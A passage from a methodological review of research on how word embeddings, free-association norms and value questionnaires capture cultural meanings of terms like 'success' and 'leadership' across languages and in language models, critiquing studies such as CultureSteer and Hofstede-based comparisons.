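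$$r=\frac{(0.02)(-0.027)+(0)(0.073)+(-0.02)(-0.047)}{\sqrt{0.02^2+0^2+0.02^2}\;\sqrt{0.027^2+0.073^2+0.047^2}}\approx 0.16$$

Alignment falls when the order and spacing of the neighbours' scores change, however high or low the scores are overall. Thompson and colleagues explain the low correlation by saying that the French words are further from "beau" than the English ones are from "beautiful", which isn't quite right. If "aimer" had scored 0.21, the French column would be 0.22, 0.21 and 0.20, still far below the English one, but the correlation would be 1.

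In the French-to-English comparison, the nearest neighbours of "beau" include "frère" (brother), "père" (father) and "fils" (son), probably because French uses "beau" in its names for relatives by marriage, such as "beau-frère" for brother-in-law. "Beau" and its English counterpart do appear alongside different words, but this is not evidence that French speakers have a different idea of beauty.

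### Which meanings align

Words for quantity, time and kinship had the highest alignment, while words for the house, basic actions and technology, and motion had the lowest. Number words and words such as "week" and "daughter" scored between 0.49 and 0.84, compared with 0.37 for "dog", 0.32 for "sad" and 0.12 for "feather". These scores look low partly because even English does not align perfectly with itself. When Thompson and colleagues aligned embeddings from two different English corpora, the average was 0.53. So "food", at 0.42, aligns across languages almost as well as a typical English word aligns with itself.

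Thompson and colleagues attribute the high scores to internal structure. Generation and sex are enough to distinguish a daughter from a grandmother, and "five" relates to "ten" in much the same way in any community that counts in tens. No comparable system fixes the meanings of "wisdom" and "success". The closest result for value terms is for the domain "emotions and values", which ranked fifteenth of 21, just below "social and political relations".

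Human judgements partly support the measure. Alignment correlated with people's ratings of how similar the two words in a pair are, at 0.33 for 201 Dutch and English pairs and 0.29 for 192 Japanese and English pairs. Averaging the Dutch pairs within domains raised the correlation to 0.60. The measure is therefore fairly good at ranking kinds of words but unreliable for any single word. If "wisdom" and the Dutch "wijsheid" aligned poorly, that would be weak evidence that Dutch speakers mean something different by the word.

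Thompson and colleagues counted how many of 92 non-linguistic traits, such as how people get their food and whom they marry, each pair of societies has in common. Languages of more similar societies aligned better, even after the researchers allowed for geographical distance and shared linguistic history. The link was strongest for words about food and drink (a correlation of 0.29), time, animals and the body. It was not significant for words about emotion and cognition, where one would expect to find many value terms. Words for social and political relations aligned somewhat better between societies with similar ways of getting food (a correlation of 0.15). The study is good evidence that culture affects everyday vocabulary, but weak evidence about value terms such as wisdom or success.

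The link also depends on how one measures meaning. Thompson and colleagues tried a second measure, based on which meanings share a single word in each language (Hungarian "hét", for example, means both "seven" and "week"). This measure had no significant relationship with cultural similarity, but it also matched human judgements of translation less well than the first.

Fu, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic similarity across languages reflects neurocognitive dimensions shaped by climate*, took concepts from the same database in 53 languages and varied the words they compared each concept with. The average correlation between languages (on a slightly stretched scale) was 0.33 with the 100 nearest neighbours and 0.42 with the whole vocabulary. It rose to 0.63 when they described each word by its closeness to 13 broad dimensions, including colour, touch, number, emotion and social life.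 On this last measure, cultural distance had no significant effect after they controlled for climate, geography and linguistic history.

Part of the rise from 0.33 to 0.42 is probably statistical. A word's nearest neighbours are all about equally close to it, as the 0.55, 0.53 and 0.51 above show, so small chance differences in the corpus can change their order. The 13 dimensions are also too coarse to reveal the differences most relevant to value terms. For example, speakers of two languages could agree that success is highly social and moderately emotional while one group connects it with parents and the other with colleagues.

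### Abstract words and connections between topics

Lewis, Cahill and colleagues (2023), in *Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages*, used Wikipedia in 35 languages and 38,500 short essays that learners of English wrote for the TOEFL, a test of English as a foreign language. The essays came from equal numbers of native speakers of 35 languages.

All the essays were in English, so comparing them doesn't depend on deciding which Korean word corresponds to "success". Each writer also answered one of the same 28 questions, and word frequencies in different groups' essays correlated at 0.84, so the groups wrote about much the same things.

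The researchers sorted words into ten groups by concreteness, using people's ratings of how directly one can experience what a word refers to. For each language, they measured the distance between every pair of words in a group, then correlated these distances between languages. The correlation is high when words that are close together in one language tend to be close together in the other, for example when "justice" is closer to "law" than to "mercy" in both.

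Languages were more alike in the more concrete groups, with a correlation between concreteness and similarity of 0.78 in the essays and 0.82 in Wikipedia. These correlations are high, but each is based on only ten group averages, and averaging hides most of the variation between individual pairs of words. Knowing that "freedom" is abstract therefore does little to predict how well it will translate.

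One possible explanation was that abstract words appear in more varied contexts in any corpus, whoever writes it. To test this, Lewis and colleagues built 35 collections of essays, each mixing writers from all the native-language groups. The effect of concreteness disappeared, which suggests that it comes from differences between the groups. However, this evidence is limited because the mixed collections were so alike, with correlations of about 0.99, that they could hardly have shown an effect.

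Their other main result came from having a program sort words into clusters by meaning. Distances within clusters were more similar across languages than distances between clusters. This was true for all 595 pairs of languages in the essays, although the average difference in correlation was only 0.058, and it was smaller still in Wikipedia. Words for food, for example, cluster together in almost every language, as do words for parts of the body, spiritual beings and human tragedies, but the distances between these clusters vary more.

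This finding is the most useful one here for value terms. The close neighbours of "success" are probably words such as "achievement" and "failure" in most languages, but a story about a successful person has to connect success with something else, perhaps a family, a company or a god. Lewis and colleagues ask whether people who write about family also tend to write about mountains, health, tragedy or injustice. Differences in these associations could reflect a cultural narrative, though the distance between two clusters of words does not show what that narrative is. The study's results are for groups of words, but essays in which people from many countries answer the same question would be a good source for studying "success" itself.

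Lewis and colleagues found that essays by speakers of the same first language resembled each other, especially essays with low marks. They also conclude that learners from Athens "think Greek" while writing in English. But people who share a first language have often also shared a school system, with the same textbooks and the same advice on how to pass an English test, so the corpus cannot separate the influence of the Greek language from that of Greek schooling.

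### The disagreement over concreteness

Thompson and colleagues found no significant relationship between a word's concreteness and its alignment across languages. Lewis and colleagues give two reasons why their own result differed. Thompson's words came from a list of everyday concepts, most of them fairly concrete, while their own 10,000 Wikipedia words were spread evenly from concrete to abstract. Thompson's method compared each word only with its 100 nearest neighbours, while theirs included both near and distant words. If relations between topics vary most, a method restricted to neighbours will miss much of the variation.

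Lewis and colleagues repeated Thompson's analysis and reported "a small negative relationship between concreteness and semantic alignment", which grew when they used their own larger set of words and comparisons. Taken literally, this means that concrete words align worse, the opposite of their main finding. The phrase may be a mistake, or they may have scored alignment so that higher numbers meant larger differences. Their supplement compares the two samples of words but gives neither the size nor the sign of the result. In it, they also attribute to Thompson and colleagues the view that abstract concepts in general are more coherent than concrete ones, a claim that does not appear in Thompson's article.

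An unsigned online notebook, *concreteness analyses*, is more helpful. It appears to come from the Lewis team, though it may not be the replication that the article mentions. On 594 of Thompson's words, it reports a correlation of +0.05 between alignment and concreteness, which is indistinguishable from zero. The Lewis team's own measure was also unrelated to concreteness on those words. Changing the method while keeping the words did not produce the effect, so the choice of words is probably the more important of the two reasons.

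Other studies divide in the same way. *Concept Space Alignment in Multilingual LLMs* (2024) reports that abstract words align better across languages than physical ones inside multilingual language models, and that the abstract words in its sample are considerably more frequent. Wang, Qin and Liu (2026), in *Where Meanings Converge and Diverge*, compared 196 basic concepts in 81 languages and found that relations among "socio-cultural" meanings were more alike than relations among meanings about nature and motion. Their socio-cultural group consists of properties, evaluations, colours, time, actions, material objects and numerals, so the result is closer to Thompson's finding about numbers and weekdays than to evidence that ideas such as justice are widely shared.

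"Abstract" is too broad a category for this purpose. "Thirty" and "Tuesday" are abstract and align very well across languages, because each has a fixed place in a small system. Words like "success" are closer to Gallie's contested concepts, so one would expect them to align less well, but an average over all abstract words cannot confirm this.

Even a reliable difference between abstract and concrete words would not be entirely cultural. *Concept Representations in Vector Space* (2026) cites earlier research in which individuals differed more in how they defined abstract concepts than concrete ones. Some of the variation between English and Hindi in a word like "freedom" may therefore come from disagreement between individuals. A study needs to measure the variation among speakers of the same language before it can interpret the variation between languages.

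### Leadership in newspapers and speeches

Researchers can study a single value term by choosing texts that discuss it. Keuscher (2025), in *Media Narratives of Leadership*, searched German national daily newspapers from 2009 to 2019 for the six kinds of leadership in GLOBE's 2004 framework. An article matched if it contained "Führungskraft" (a manager or executive) or "Manager" and at least one of a few adjectives or descriptions. Of 281,598 articles, 2,846 matched, which is 1% (Keuscher gives 10%).

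| Kind of leadership | Search terms, in English | Matching articles | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | autonomous, self-reliant, independent, unique | 1,306 | 46% |
| Humane-oriented | – | 598 | 21% |
| Charismatic | visionary, inspiring, honest, performance-oriented | 421 | 15% |
| Participative | participative, democratic | 399 | 14% |
| Team-oriented | collaborative, team player, diplomatic, administrative, competent | 110 | 4% |
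| Self-protective | egocentric, status-conscious, conflict-causing, face-saving, procedural | 12 | 0.4% |

The dash marks a gap in the published list of search terms, which gives the self-protective terms twice and leaves out the humane-oriented ones.

Keuscher interprets the high share for autonomous leadership as reflecting a German cultural preference for self-directed decision-makers. At least part of it may instead result from the choice of search terms. "Unabhängig" ("independent") is an everyday word, and "unabhängig von" means "regardless of", so an article can match without describing any leader as independent. "Konfliktverursachend" ("conflict-causing"), by contrast, is rare in any newspaper. A fairer test would compare how common each word is in articles about managers and in other articles.

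In addition, 76% of the matches come from two papers, the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung and the business daily Handelsblatt. Bild accounts for about half of the combined readership but supplied 3% of the matches. The results therefore describe the vocabulary of the business and quality press more than the vocabulary most German newspaper readers see.

Team-oriented leadership makes up only 4% of the matches, yet it came near the top in the newest GLOBE survey. Perhaps journalists write about individual executives because individuals make better stories, while managers say they value teamwork when asked. Or perhaps the search terms missed it, since a reporter can describe good teamwork without using "collaborative" or "team player". Either way, the newspaper figures can't substitute for the survey.

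In *The Language of Pandemic Leaderships*, Montiel, Uyheng and Dela Paz analysed 1,201 speeches that national leaders in 26 countries gave during the Covid-19 pandemic. They identified five recurring storylines: enforcing system-wide measures, upholding global unity, encouraging communities to cooperate, stirring national feeling and assuring people that the government was responding. The speeches differed by country in how much they stressed individual agency or social structure, and hierarchy or equality.

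These storylines resemble cultural narratives because each gives the leader a role. But they show how leaders presented themselves in an emergency, and their listeners may have had different ideas of good leadership.

In *Predicting leadership perception with large-scale natural language data*, Bhatia, Olivola and colleagues (2021) used embeddings built from text to predict how far people see someone as a leader. Researchers could do the same separately for several languages, and test whether Hindi text predicts Indian judgements better than English text does. That would be a much stricter test than comparing the words nearest to "leadership" in Hindi and English embeddings, because the embeddings would have to predict people's judgements.

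### What word patterns leave open

If one language's Wikipedia has many articles on companies and another's has many on saints, "success" will have different neighbours in the two, even if speakers of both languages mean the same thing by it. *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space* (2025) warns that similarities between languages in models may partly reflect which topics people in different regions write about online. Thompson and colleagues obtained similar results from film subtitles and general web text, and Lewis and colleagues' essays hold the topics nearly constant, so topic mix cannot explain everything in those studies. Topic mix remains a serious problem for anyone who compares a single value term in two encyclopaedias.

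The type of text matters as well as the topic. Lewis and colleagues acknowledge that they had no comparable samples of fiction, poetry or conversation. People probably learn what a wise person is like more from novels, sermons and talk about their relatives than from encyclopaedia articles, so the studies have the least data on the kinds of text likely to be richest in cultural narratives.

Words with several senses are also a problem, because the embeddings in both studies give each word a single list of numbers that blends all its uses. "Führung", for example, can mean leadership or a guided tour, and a corpus full of museum announcements would move it away from "leadership" without any change in what Germans expect of a leader. The problem may be worse for abstract words, which had an average of 2.94 dictionary senses in the sample used by *Concept Space Alignment in Multilingual LLMs*,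 against 1.96 for physical words. Embeddings that depend on the surrounding sentence can separate the senses, but Lewis and colleagues say they did not have enough text to use them.

Translation, by contrast, can make languages look more alike than they are. Film subtitles are largely translations, and Wikipedia editors often translate articles from English. If a Turkish article about a famous entrepreneur follows an English one sentence by sentence, the Turkish word for "success" appears near translations of the words that surround "success" in the English article. High alignment then shows that Turkish readers encounter the English associations, which matters for a language model trained on that text. But it is poor evidence of what Turkish speakers associate with success in their own writing.

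The choice of words introduces a related bias. Thompson and colleagues deliberately studied highly translatable words, and Lewis and colleagues used Google Translate to find equivalents in Wikipedia. Both methods are reasonable for comparing thousands of words, but they leave out any value term that has no ready equivalent. Such a study would include the Akan words from the Ghanaian interviews only as translations of "success" or "flourishing", if at all.

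People also leave some of their beliefs out of their writing and write some things they don't believe. A newspaper has more reason to report on a man who sold his company for a fortune than on one who worked steadily and raised two children, even in a town where most readers would call the second man successful. The words near "success" in American news would quite possibly resemble the fame and fortune that respondents to the US Success Index attributed to society more than the respondents' own definition of success.

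Corpus studies have the most trouble showing whether writers endorse the ideas they associate with a word, because cosine similarity does not distinguish praise from warning. The TOEFL essays are full of explicit opinions, but students wrote them to get a good mark. A student who believes that success means looking after her parents may still write about goals and hard work if that is the essay she has practised.

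## What word-association tests find in models

In a free-association test, the participant sees a cue word and types the first word that comes to mind. This leaves much less time to choose words that suit a reader than writing an essay or a news report does. Psychologists have used the test since the 1880s, and language models can take it too, which allows a fairly direct comparison of people and models on the same words. Like a corpus study, the test measures associations but cannot show whether the person or model endorses them.

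### The Small World of Words

The largest source of human answers is the Small World of Words, an online project that collects associations in 20 languages. Volunteers type up to three responses to each cue, and researchers publish tables of how often people gave each response. Psychologists call these tables "norms", although they only describe what people answered. In *The "Small World of Words" German Free-Association Norms*, Aeschbach, Mata and colleagues (2026) present the German part, which took 13 years. About 22,000 people each answered 14 to 18 cues, and the published tables cover 5,877 cues with 55 people's responses to each.

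The researchers also counted the responses to all cues in each of six languages. "Money" is in the top ten in all six, and "work" and "water" are in five. "Family" appears only in the German top ten and "cute" only in the Mandarin one. Aeschbach and colleagues suggest that the frequency of a response can indicate how important it is in a culture. The counts are weaker evidence than this implies, because the cue lists differ between languages, and a list with many cues about jobs and shops will produce more "money".

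They then built a network for each of five languages by connecting cues to their responses. The networks had much the same shape, with tight local clusters and short paths between them. But shape does not depend on which words connect, so a network where "success" leads to "family" could have the same statistics as one where it leads to "money".

Association norms contain information that text lacks. The best embeddings built from German word associations had an average correlation of 0.73 with people's judgements of how closely two words are related, compared with 0.52 and 0.49 for two sets of embeddings built from text. The test words were mostly everyday ones, with a bias towards concrete nouns, so the advantage may be different for value terms. The volunteers were also unrepresentative, as 71% were women and 65% of those who reported their education had a degree, roughly twice the proportion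 among adults in Germany.

### Ranking words by probability

People in a country differ in what they associate with a word, so one answer from a model is a poor match for the country's associations. *From Word to World* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) therefore ranks many words by the model's probabilities. For the cue "success", the prompt would say that when success is mentioned, people often associate it with the following words. The researchers then score each candidate word by its highest probability at any of the next few positions in the text, which allows for a model that begins with filler such as "I think". If the model splits a word into several pieces, they average the probabilities of the pieces.

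They compare this ranking with the list of words people gave, ordered from most to least frequent. Plain recall is the share of people's words that appear among the model's top *K* words. Dai and colleagues preferred a measure that gives more credit for the commonest associations, which they call position-weighted recall. The word in position *i* of the human list has a weight of 1/*i*:

$$\text{PWR@}K=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{i}\,I(a_i\in\text{Top-}K)}{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{i}}$$

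Here *N* is the length of the human list, and *I* is 1 if the model's top *K* words include the human word *a<sub>i</sub>* and 0 if they don't. Suppose people most often answer "success" with "money", then "failure", "work" and "family", and the model's top words include "money" and "work" but neither of the others. Plain recall is 2/4, or 0.50. Weighted recall is

$$\frac{1+\frac{1}{3}}{1+\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{3}+\frac{1}{4}}=\frac{1.333}{2.083}\approx 0.64$$

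A model that found "failure" and "family" instead would also have a plain recall of 0.50, but its weighted recall would be 0.36.

The measure uses the order of the human list but not the counts, so the top word has the same weight whether half the participants gave it or one in twenty did. It also ignores the order of the model's top 20 words, so "money" counts the same in first place as in twentieth. A perfect score may also be impossible. If the human list has 40 words, a model that recovers the 20 most common scores 84 out of 100 at *K* = 20, and the best possible score at *K* = 3 is 43. The scores are therefore useful for comparing models or groups, but much less useful for measuring what percentage of a culture a model has mastered.

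### American associations come first

Dai and colleagues used word-association norms from the United States, the United Kingdom, Oceania (Australia and New Zealand together) and mainland China. They matched English and Chinese cues through a dictionary of basic vocabulary, which left 881 cues in 22 categories, and kept 30% of them for testing. They used two small models from 2024, Llama 3.1 8B from the American company Meta and Qwen 2.5 7B from the Chinese company Alibaba.

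With no culture in the prompt and no extra training, Llama scored 43 for the United States at *K* = 20, 36 for the United Kingdom, 34 for Oceania and 24 for China. Qwen scored 36, 30, 28 and 24 respectively. The order is the same for both models, including when *K* is 3, 5 or 10. Dai and colleagues conclude that the models lean towards American culture.

For the three English-speaking groups, a more mundane explanation is possible, because they had very different numbers of participants. Dai and colleagues cut the lists of associated words to the same length, but that doesn't make the lists equally reliable. The twentieth word may come from several people in a large sample but from one person's private association in a small one. The Oceanian associations with "red" include "Jamie", "camera" and "freckles", which no model could be expected to predict. They also include "bureaucracy", presumably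 through "red tape". Dai and colleagues present this as a cultural difference from Britain, but it may be chance, since the British complain about red tape too.

If the American group was the largest, as seems likely, its list would be the easiest to predict even for a model with no cultural leaning. The results after training fit this explanation, though more American training data might also account for them. After Dai and colleagues trained Llama on associations from each group, it still scored 80 for the United States, 62 for the United Kingdom and 59 for Oceania. Researchers could test the explanation by splitting the American participants into two random halves, measuring how well one half's list predicts the other's, and doing the same for the other groups. Without such a figure, the seven-point difference between the United States and the United Kingdom is weak evidence of cultural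 bias.

The low Chinese scores are harder to explain by sample size alone, since the Chinese norms contain over two million responses. But only the Chinese participants answered in Chinese, so their group's scores depend on how well a model handles the language as well as how well it knows the culture. The scoring rule may also affect the results, because when a model splits a word into several pieces, the rule averages their probabilities. A word whose two pieces have probabilities of 0.01 and 0.60 scores 0.305, which is higher than a one-piece word with a probability of 0.10, although multiplying the two probabilities gives only 0.006. Models split Chinese and English differently, so this rule may favour one language over the other, and the published scores don't show which.

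Dai and colleagues ran a check with translated material and concluded from it that the gap comes from culture, not the language of the prompt. Translation helps with the model's weakness in Chinese, but it can also turn a common Chinese response into a rare English word or a whole phrase, which the model would be unlikely to rank highly regardless of what it had learned about China. The Chinese gap is probably partly cultural, but we don't know how much.

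#### Values, society and thinking

The overall scores cover animals, tools and body parts as well as more abstract words. Dai and colleagues sort their 22 categories into three groups: global knowledge, perceptual experience, and what they call cultural ideologies, which include values and society. The two untreated models score almost the same on China overall (24.1 for Qwen and 24.0 for Llama), but in the categories for values and for cognition, Qwen's associations are closer to the Chinese norms and Llama's are closer to the English-language ones. This suggests that where a model comes from may affect its associations with evaluative words more than its associations with "dog" or "hammer".

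This is only suggestive, because the researchers plot these results without giving figures, and 30% of 881 cues across 22 categories is about 12 test words per category. One or two words could noticeably change a category's result. The category closest to value terms, "emotion and values", is also not a close match, since the example cues Dai and colleagues give ("joyful", "love" and "hate") are mostly words for feelings.

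### Training a model on a culture's associations

Dai and colleagues also tried to change the associations, with a method they call CultureSteer. Before a model chooses its next word, it has turned the prompt into an embedding, *h*. CultureSteer adds a small shift to it:

$$\tilde{h}=h+\epsilon\,hW_c$$

Each culture *c* has its own table of numbers *W<sub>c</sub>*, which the model learns from that culture's association norms. The training also adjusts the rest of the model with LoRA, a fine-tuning method that takes little compute. A user selects "China" or "United Kingdom" as a setting and doesn't have to mention it in the prompt. The factor ε, set at 0.001, keeps the shift small. Other researchers have found such shifts without any association data.

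The scores improved a great deal. As a control, Dai and colleagues also trained the models on associations without the culture-specific shift, which shows where the improvement came from. The table gives position-weighted recall at *K* = 20.

| Model and group | Untreated | Culture in the prompt | Trained without the shift | CultureSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, United States | 42.5 | 61.0 | 76.1 | 80.1 |
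| Llama, United Kingdom | 35.9 | 49.3 | 58.9 | 61.9 |
| Llama, Oceania | 33.7 | 45.9 | 55.9 | 58.8 |
| Llama, China | 24.0 | 29.8 | 32.1 | 33.5 |
| Qwen, United States | 35.9 | 50.7 | 68.3 | 72.1 |
| Qwen, United Kingdom | 30.0 | 39.9 | 54.6 | 57.5 |
| Qwen, Oceania | 28.4 | 37.6 | 50.7 | 52.2 |
| Qwen, China | 24.1 | 42.8 | 44.3 | 58.8 |

Most of the gain comes from learning to do the test. For Llama, training without the shift accounts for 85% to 89% of the improvement in every group, and for Qwen it accounts for about nine-tenths in the three English-speaking groups. (The article gives two slightly different sets of CultureSteer scores for Qwen on the United States and United Kingdom, but both lead to the same conclusion.) The models learned to give the kind of answers found in the Small World of Words, which are short, common words, often opposites of the cue or words that usually go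 with it. They weren't simply memorising answers, because the training and test cues are different words. A model without this training may already encode what Americans associate with "red" and still continue the prompt in some other way.

The prompting results also suggest that Llama's associations are not American by default. Llama's American score rose by 18 points when the prompt named the United States, but it should have changed little if the associations were already American. Perhaps the longer prompt made the task clearer, in which case the scores from the shorter prompt understate the models' knowledge of every group.

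Qwen's Chinese score is the exception. It rose by another 14 points with the shift, about two-fifths of the total gain, while Llama's rose by 1.4. Qwen learned something specific to the Chinese norms that Llama mostly could not. It is less clear whether this was culture, since the Chinese setting is also the only one that uses Chinese words.

Llama scored 56.0 on Australian and New Zealand associations with the British shift, and 55.9 with either the Chinese shift or no shift. If the shifts represented cultures, the British one should have helped clearly more than the Chinese one, because British culture is closer to those of Australia and New Zealand. The shifts may reflect peculiarities of each set of norms more than anything Britain and Australia have in common.

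Dai and colleagues say that CultureSteer mitigates bias, and every group's score did go up. But the gap between the United States and China grew from 19 points to 47 in Llama, and from 12 to 13 in Qwen. CultureSteer reduced bias if that means capturing each group's associations better, as Qwen did for Chinese ones, but it made Llama far more biased if bias means the difference between groups.

The best evidence that the training taught the models more than word association comes from two other tests, one using questions from the World Values Survey and the other, BLEnD, asking about everyday life in different countries. CultureSteer raised 13 of 14 scores, typically by two to six points, and lowered only Llama's score on American survey answers. These gains are encouraging, but Dai and colleagues report no scores for models trained without the shift, so the general training could be responsible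 here too.

### What leaders are and what they should be

In *Using Large Language Models to Understand Leadership Perception and Expectation*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues used fill-in-the-blank sentences to separate what people think leaders are like from what they want leaders to be. Neither word associations nor cosine similarity can distinguish the two. The researchers tested 12 BERT models, an older type of language model that learns by filling in missing words. "The ___ is bold" tests perception, and "A ___ should be bold" tests expectation. For each sentence, the model gives the probability that the missing word is "leader", "worker", "employer" or "employee".

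Zhang and colleagues compare opposite adjectives, using 12 pairs for each of five broad personality traits. If "leader" is four times as probable in the sentence with "bold" as in the one with "timid", and "worker" is equally probable in both, the models associate boldness with leaders more than with workers. Taking logarithms turns the ratio into a difference, which the researchers divide by its typical spread to get an effect size, about 1 in this example.

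| Trait | Leaders are | Leaders should be |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeable | −0.14 | 0.02 |
| Conscientious | 0.08 | 0.29 |
| Emotionally stable | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| Extraverted | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| Intellectual or open | 0.11 | 0.08 |

Positive numbers mean a stronger association with leaders and employers than with workers and employees. So in these models, leaders are more outgoing and less pleasant than the people under them, but ought to be more careful and calmer. Trait and sentence type together explained only 1.9% of the variance in the scores, so the averages hide a lot of variation. Part of the result may come from the word "employer", which often refers to a company. A sentence about a disagreeable employer could be about low pay rather than anyone's personality.

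Of all the adjectives, those most typical of leaders were decisive, bold, serene, imperturbable and understanding. Some of this fits the GLOBE surveys, where managers everywhere saw irritability as a hindrance. But Zhang and colleagues used only English models, and they note that nobody can tell how much of the training text came from employees and how much from their bosses. Management advice also tends to begin with "A leader should be", so the expectations may belong largely to people who write such advice. The study therefore can't show whether the models' idea of leadership is American or widely shared. Researchers could use its method to find out by writing matching sentences in Hindi or Arabic and comparing the models' answers with what managers told GLOBE in countries where those languages are spoken.

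Even this small experiment shows that "the model's idea of a leader" is ambiguous, much as "the American idea of success" was in the US Success Index. The clearest example is extraversion, which is the trait most strongly linked to leaders in sentences about what they are but makes almost no difference in sentences about what they should be. A study that collected only the words near "leader" would probably report that the models favour extraverted leaders.

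### One typical person or a hundred different ones

Researchers have also given models nearly the same association test that people take. For *The "LLM World of Words" English free association norms*, Abramski, Improta and colleagues (2024) asked three models for three associations with each of about 12,000 English cues, repeating each request 100 times to match 100 human participants. After cleaning, the human data contained 116,640 different responses, compared with 105,367 from Llama 3, 41,369 from Mistral and 15,275 from Claude 3.5 Haiku. Some of that variety is meaningless, since Mistral, for instance, often answered with "output" or "association", apparently picking up words from the instructions.

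A count over the whole vocabulary can also hide what happens with a single cue. *Modeling the Human Lexicon under Temperature Variations* (Rodriguez, Candito and Huyghe, 2026) compares people's and models' first responses to 490 cues. One hundred people gave 30 different first responses to "beach", and 47% of those people said "sand". Mistral gave 17 different responses, Llama gave 4, and a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen answered "sand" all 100 times. Across all the cues, people averaged 38.4 different responses per cue, compared with 14.5 for Mistral, 6.8 for Llama and 1.4 for Qwen.

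Raising a model's temperature setting makes its choices more random. At a temperature of 2, twice the usual value, Mistral's average rose to 33.8 different responses per cue, close to the human figure, but the responses became much less like human ones. Rodriguez and colleagues measured this similarity as the number of standard deviations by which a response's share of human answers exceeds the average share for that cue. People's own answers averaged 1.67, while Mistral's fell from 1.50 to 0.63 as its temperature rose from 1 to 2. Qwen's stayed near 2.5 at every temperature, and it still gave fewer than three different responses per cue. None of the models matched the human pattern of a few popular answers and many rare, personal ones.

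Rodriguez and colleagues say that Qwen resembles one prototypical person, while the smaller models are more like a group of individuals. They think size is the main reason, which may be right, but they tested only one larger model, and it also came from a different developer with its own post-training. They do report that Xiao and others found reduced variety in GPT-4o and a 70-billion-parameter Llama too. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) also found that people's associations covered a broader range of words than models' did, and that human and model networks shared fewer than half of their words. The models named here are all at least two years old, and the strongest current models may behave differently.

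If the pattern holds, it is a form of cultural bias that comparing averages will miss. Suppose 40% of English speakers answer "success" with "money", and the rest say "failure", "family", "exam" and thirty other things. A model that says "money" every time gives the most common answer but leaves out the answers of the other 60%. The first associations to disappear would be those in the minority in English-language data, including those of many people in India or Nigeria who use English every day.

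### Value terms as cues

So far these tests provide little evidence about wisdom, leadership or success in particular. Rodriguez and colleagues chose their cues at random and report averages, and Dai and colleagues' list of basic vocabulary was not designed to study value terms. Still, there are several reasons to expect models to do worse with these terms than with "beach".

Rodriguez and colleagues mention an earlier study by Abramski's group in which people gave more varied responses to abstract cues than to concrete ones, while models showed no such difference. A model whose responses to "spoon" and "wisdom" are equally uniform therefore misses more of the human variety on "wisdom".

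Rodriguez and colleagues found that people tend to answer abstract cues with something more concrete, and do so more than models do. A person might answer "success" with "trophy" or "my sister", while a model might answer "achievement". The difference was small, but stories about success are told through objects and relatives, so a model could match the word's dictionary sense fairly well and still leave out much of the cultural narrative.

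Value terms also express approval, which may affect a model's associations. *The truth is no diaper* (Vintar and Javoršek, 2025) compared human and model associations with emotional words in Slovenian. The overlap was moderate, and the models' answers were more predictable and tended to intensify the emotion in the cue. No one seems to have tested whether the same happens with "success", but if it does, a model's associations would be more positive than people's, with fewer words like "stress" and "luck".

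*The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models* (2026) reanalysed the human and model norms and found that more abstract cues draw more masculine associations in both. The study used language models to score how masculine each response is, so some of the agreement between people and models may come from the scoring. Still, masculine associations with "wisdom" in English could come from the word's abstractness rather than from ideas about who is wise, so a researcher who finds them should check whether "quantity" has them too.

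A proper test is feasible, at least for languages with large norms. Researchers could choose twenty or thirty value terms that appear as cues in several languages, then compare the responses from a random half of each group with those from the other half and with a model's. This would show, for example, whether a model's responses to "success" differ more from Chinese participants' than those participants' differ from each other. As with a metaphor test, researchers would also need to read the answers, because they couldn't tell from a score of 40 whether the missing word was "exam", "mother" or "luck".

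## What questionnaires put to models can show

Researchers can use a questionnaire to ask a person or a model directly what they approve of, which they can't do with a word-association test. They have decades of human answers to questions about promotion, obedience and national pride, so they can easily give a model the same questions and see whose values its answers resemble. Much of the evidence that language models lean towards American or Western European values comes from such tests.

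### From a survey question to a score

A survey written for people needs some adjustment before a model will answer it. One prompt in *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025) first asks the model not to repeat that it is an AI without preferences. It then tells the model to "reply from the perspective of an American person" and asks how important moderation (having few desires) is. The model must pick a number from 1 (of utmost importance) to 5 (of very little or no importance) and give no explanation.

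Naming a culture in this way is called cultural prompting. The researchers compared it with prompts that asked only for a human's perspective. They used 11 languages, and native speakers checked the translations. A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so they ran each version 12 times. Across ten models, 63 questions, 11 countries and four kinds of prompt, these runs produced 332,640 answers.

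Without the instruction about perspective, GPT-4 sometimes rated leisure time as very important and sometimes as not at all important, with the explanation that an AI doesn't need leisure. An average of those answers would describe neither a person nor an AI. Translation can also change the question. One World Values Survey question refers to casual sex in the English version, sex with frequently changing partners in the German version, and sex outside marriage in the Arabic version. A model's answers in German and Arabic may therefore differ because the questions differ.

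The next step is to compare the answers with a country's. Many studies use the Values Survey Module, a set of 24 questions from the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede that yields scores on six dimensions. The dimension closest to the subject here is "motivation towards achievement and success", which Hofstede originally called masculinity. Its formula uses the average answers (*m*) to four questions about an ideal job:

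$$35\,(m_{\text{colleagues}}-m_{\text{recognition}})+35\,(m_{\text{area}}-m_{\text{promotion}})+C$$

Low answers mean high importance, so the score rises when recognition and promotion matter more than pleasant colleagues and a desirable place to live. The constant *C* shifts every score by the same amount.

A model's distance from a country is then the sum of the gaps between their scores on the six dimensions. The table shows this calculation for GPT-5 and two countries, the United States and China. It uses Hofstede's scores for the countries and GPT-5's answers in *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* to English prompts that named no country.

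| Dimension | GPT-5 | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power distance (acceptance of unequal power) | 22.5 | 40 | 80 |
| Individualism | 85 | 91 | 20 |
| Achievement and success | 65.75 | 62 | 66 |
| Uncertainty avoidance | 26.25 | 46 | 30 |
| Long-term orientation | 45.25 | 26 | 87 |
| Indulgence | 78.5 | 68 | 24 |
| GPT-5's total distance | | 76.75 | 222.75 |

GPT-5 is much closer to the United States than to China overall, but on achievement and success its score is almost exactly the same as China's. The two countries are only four points apart on that dimension, so one can infer almost nothing about success from a finding that GPT-5 is "aligned with the United States".

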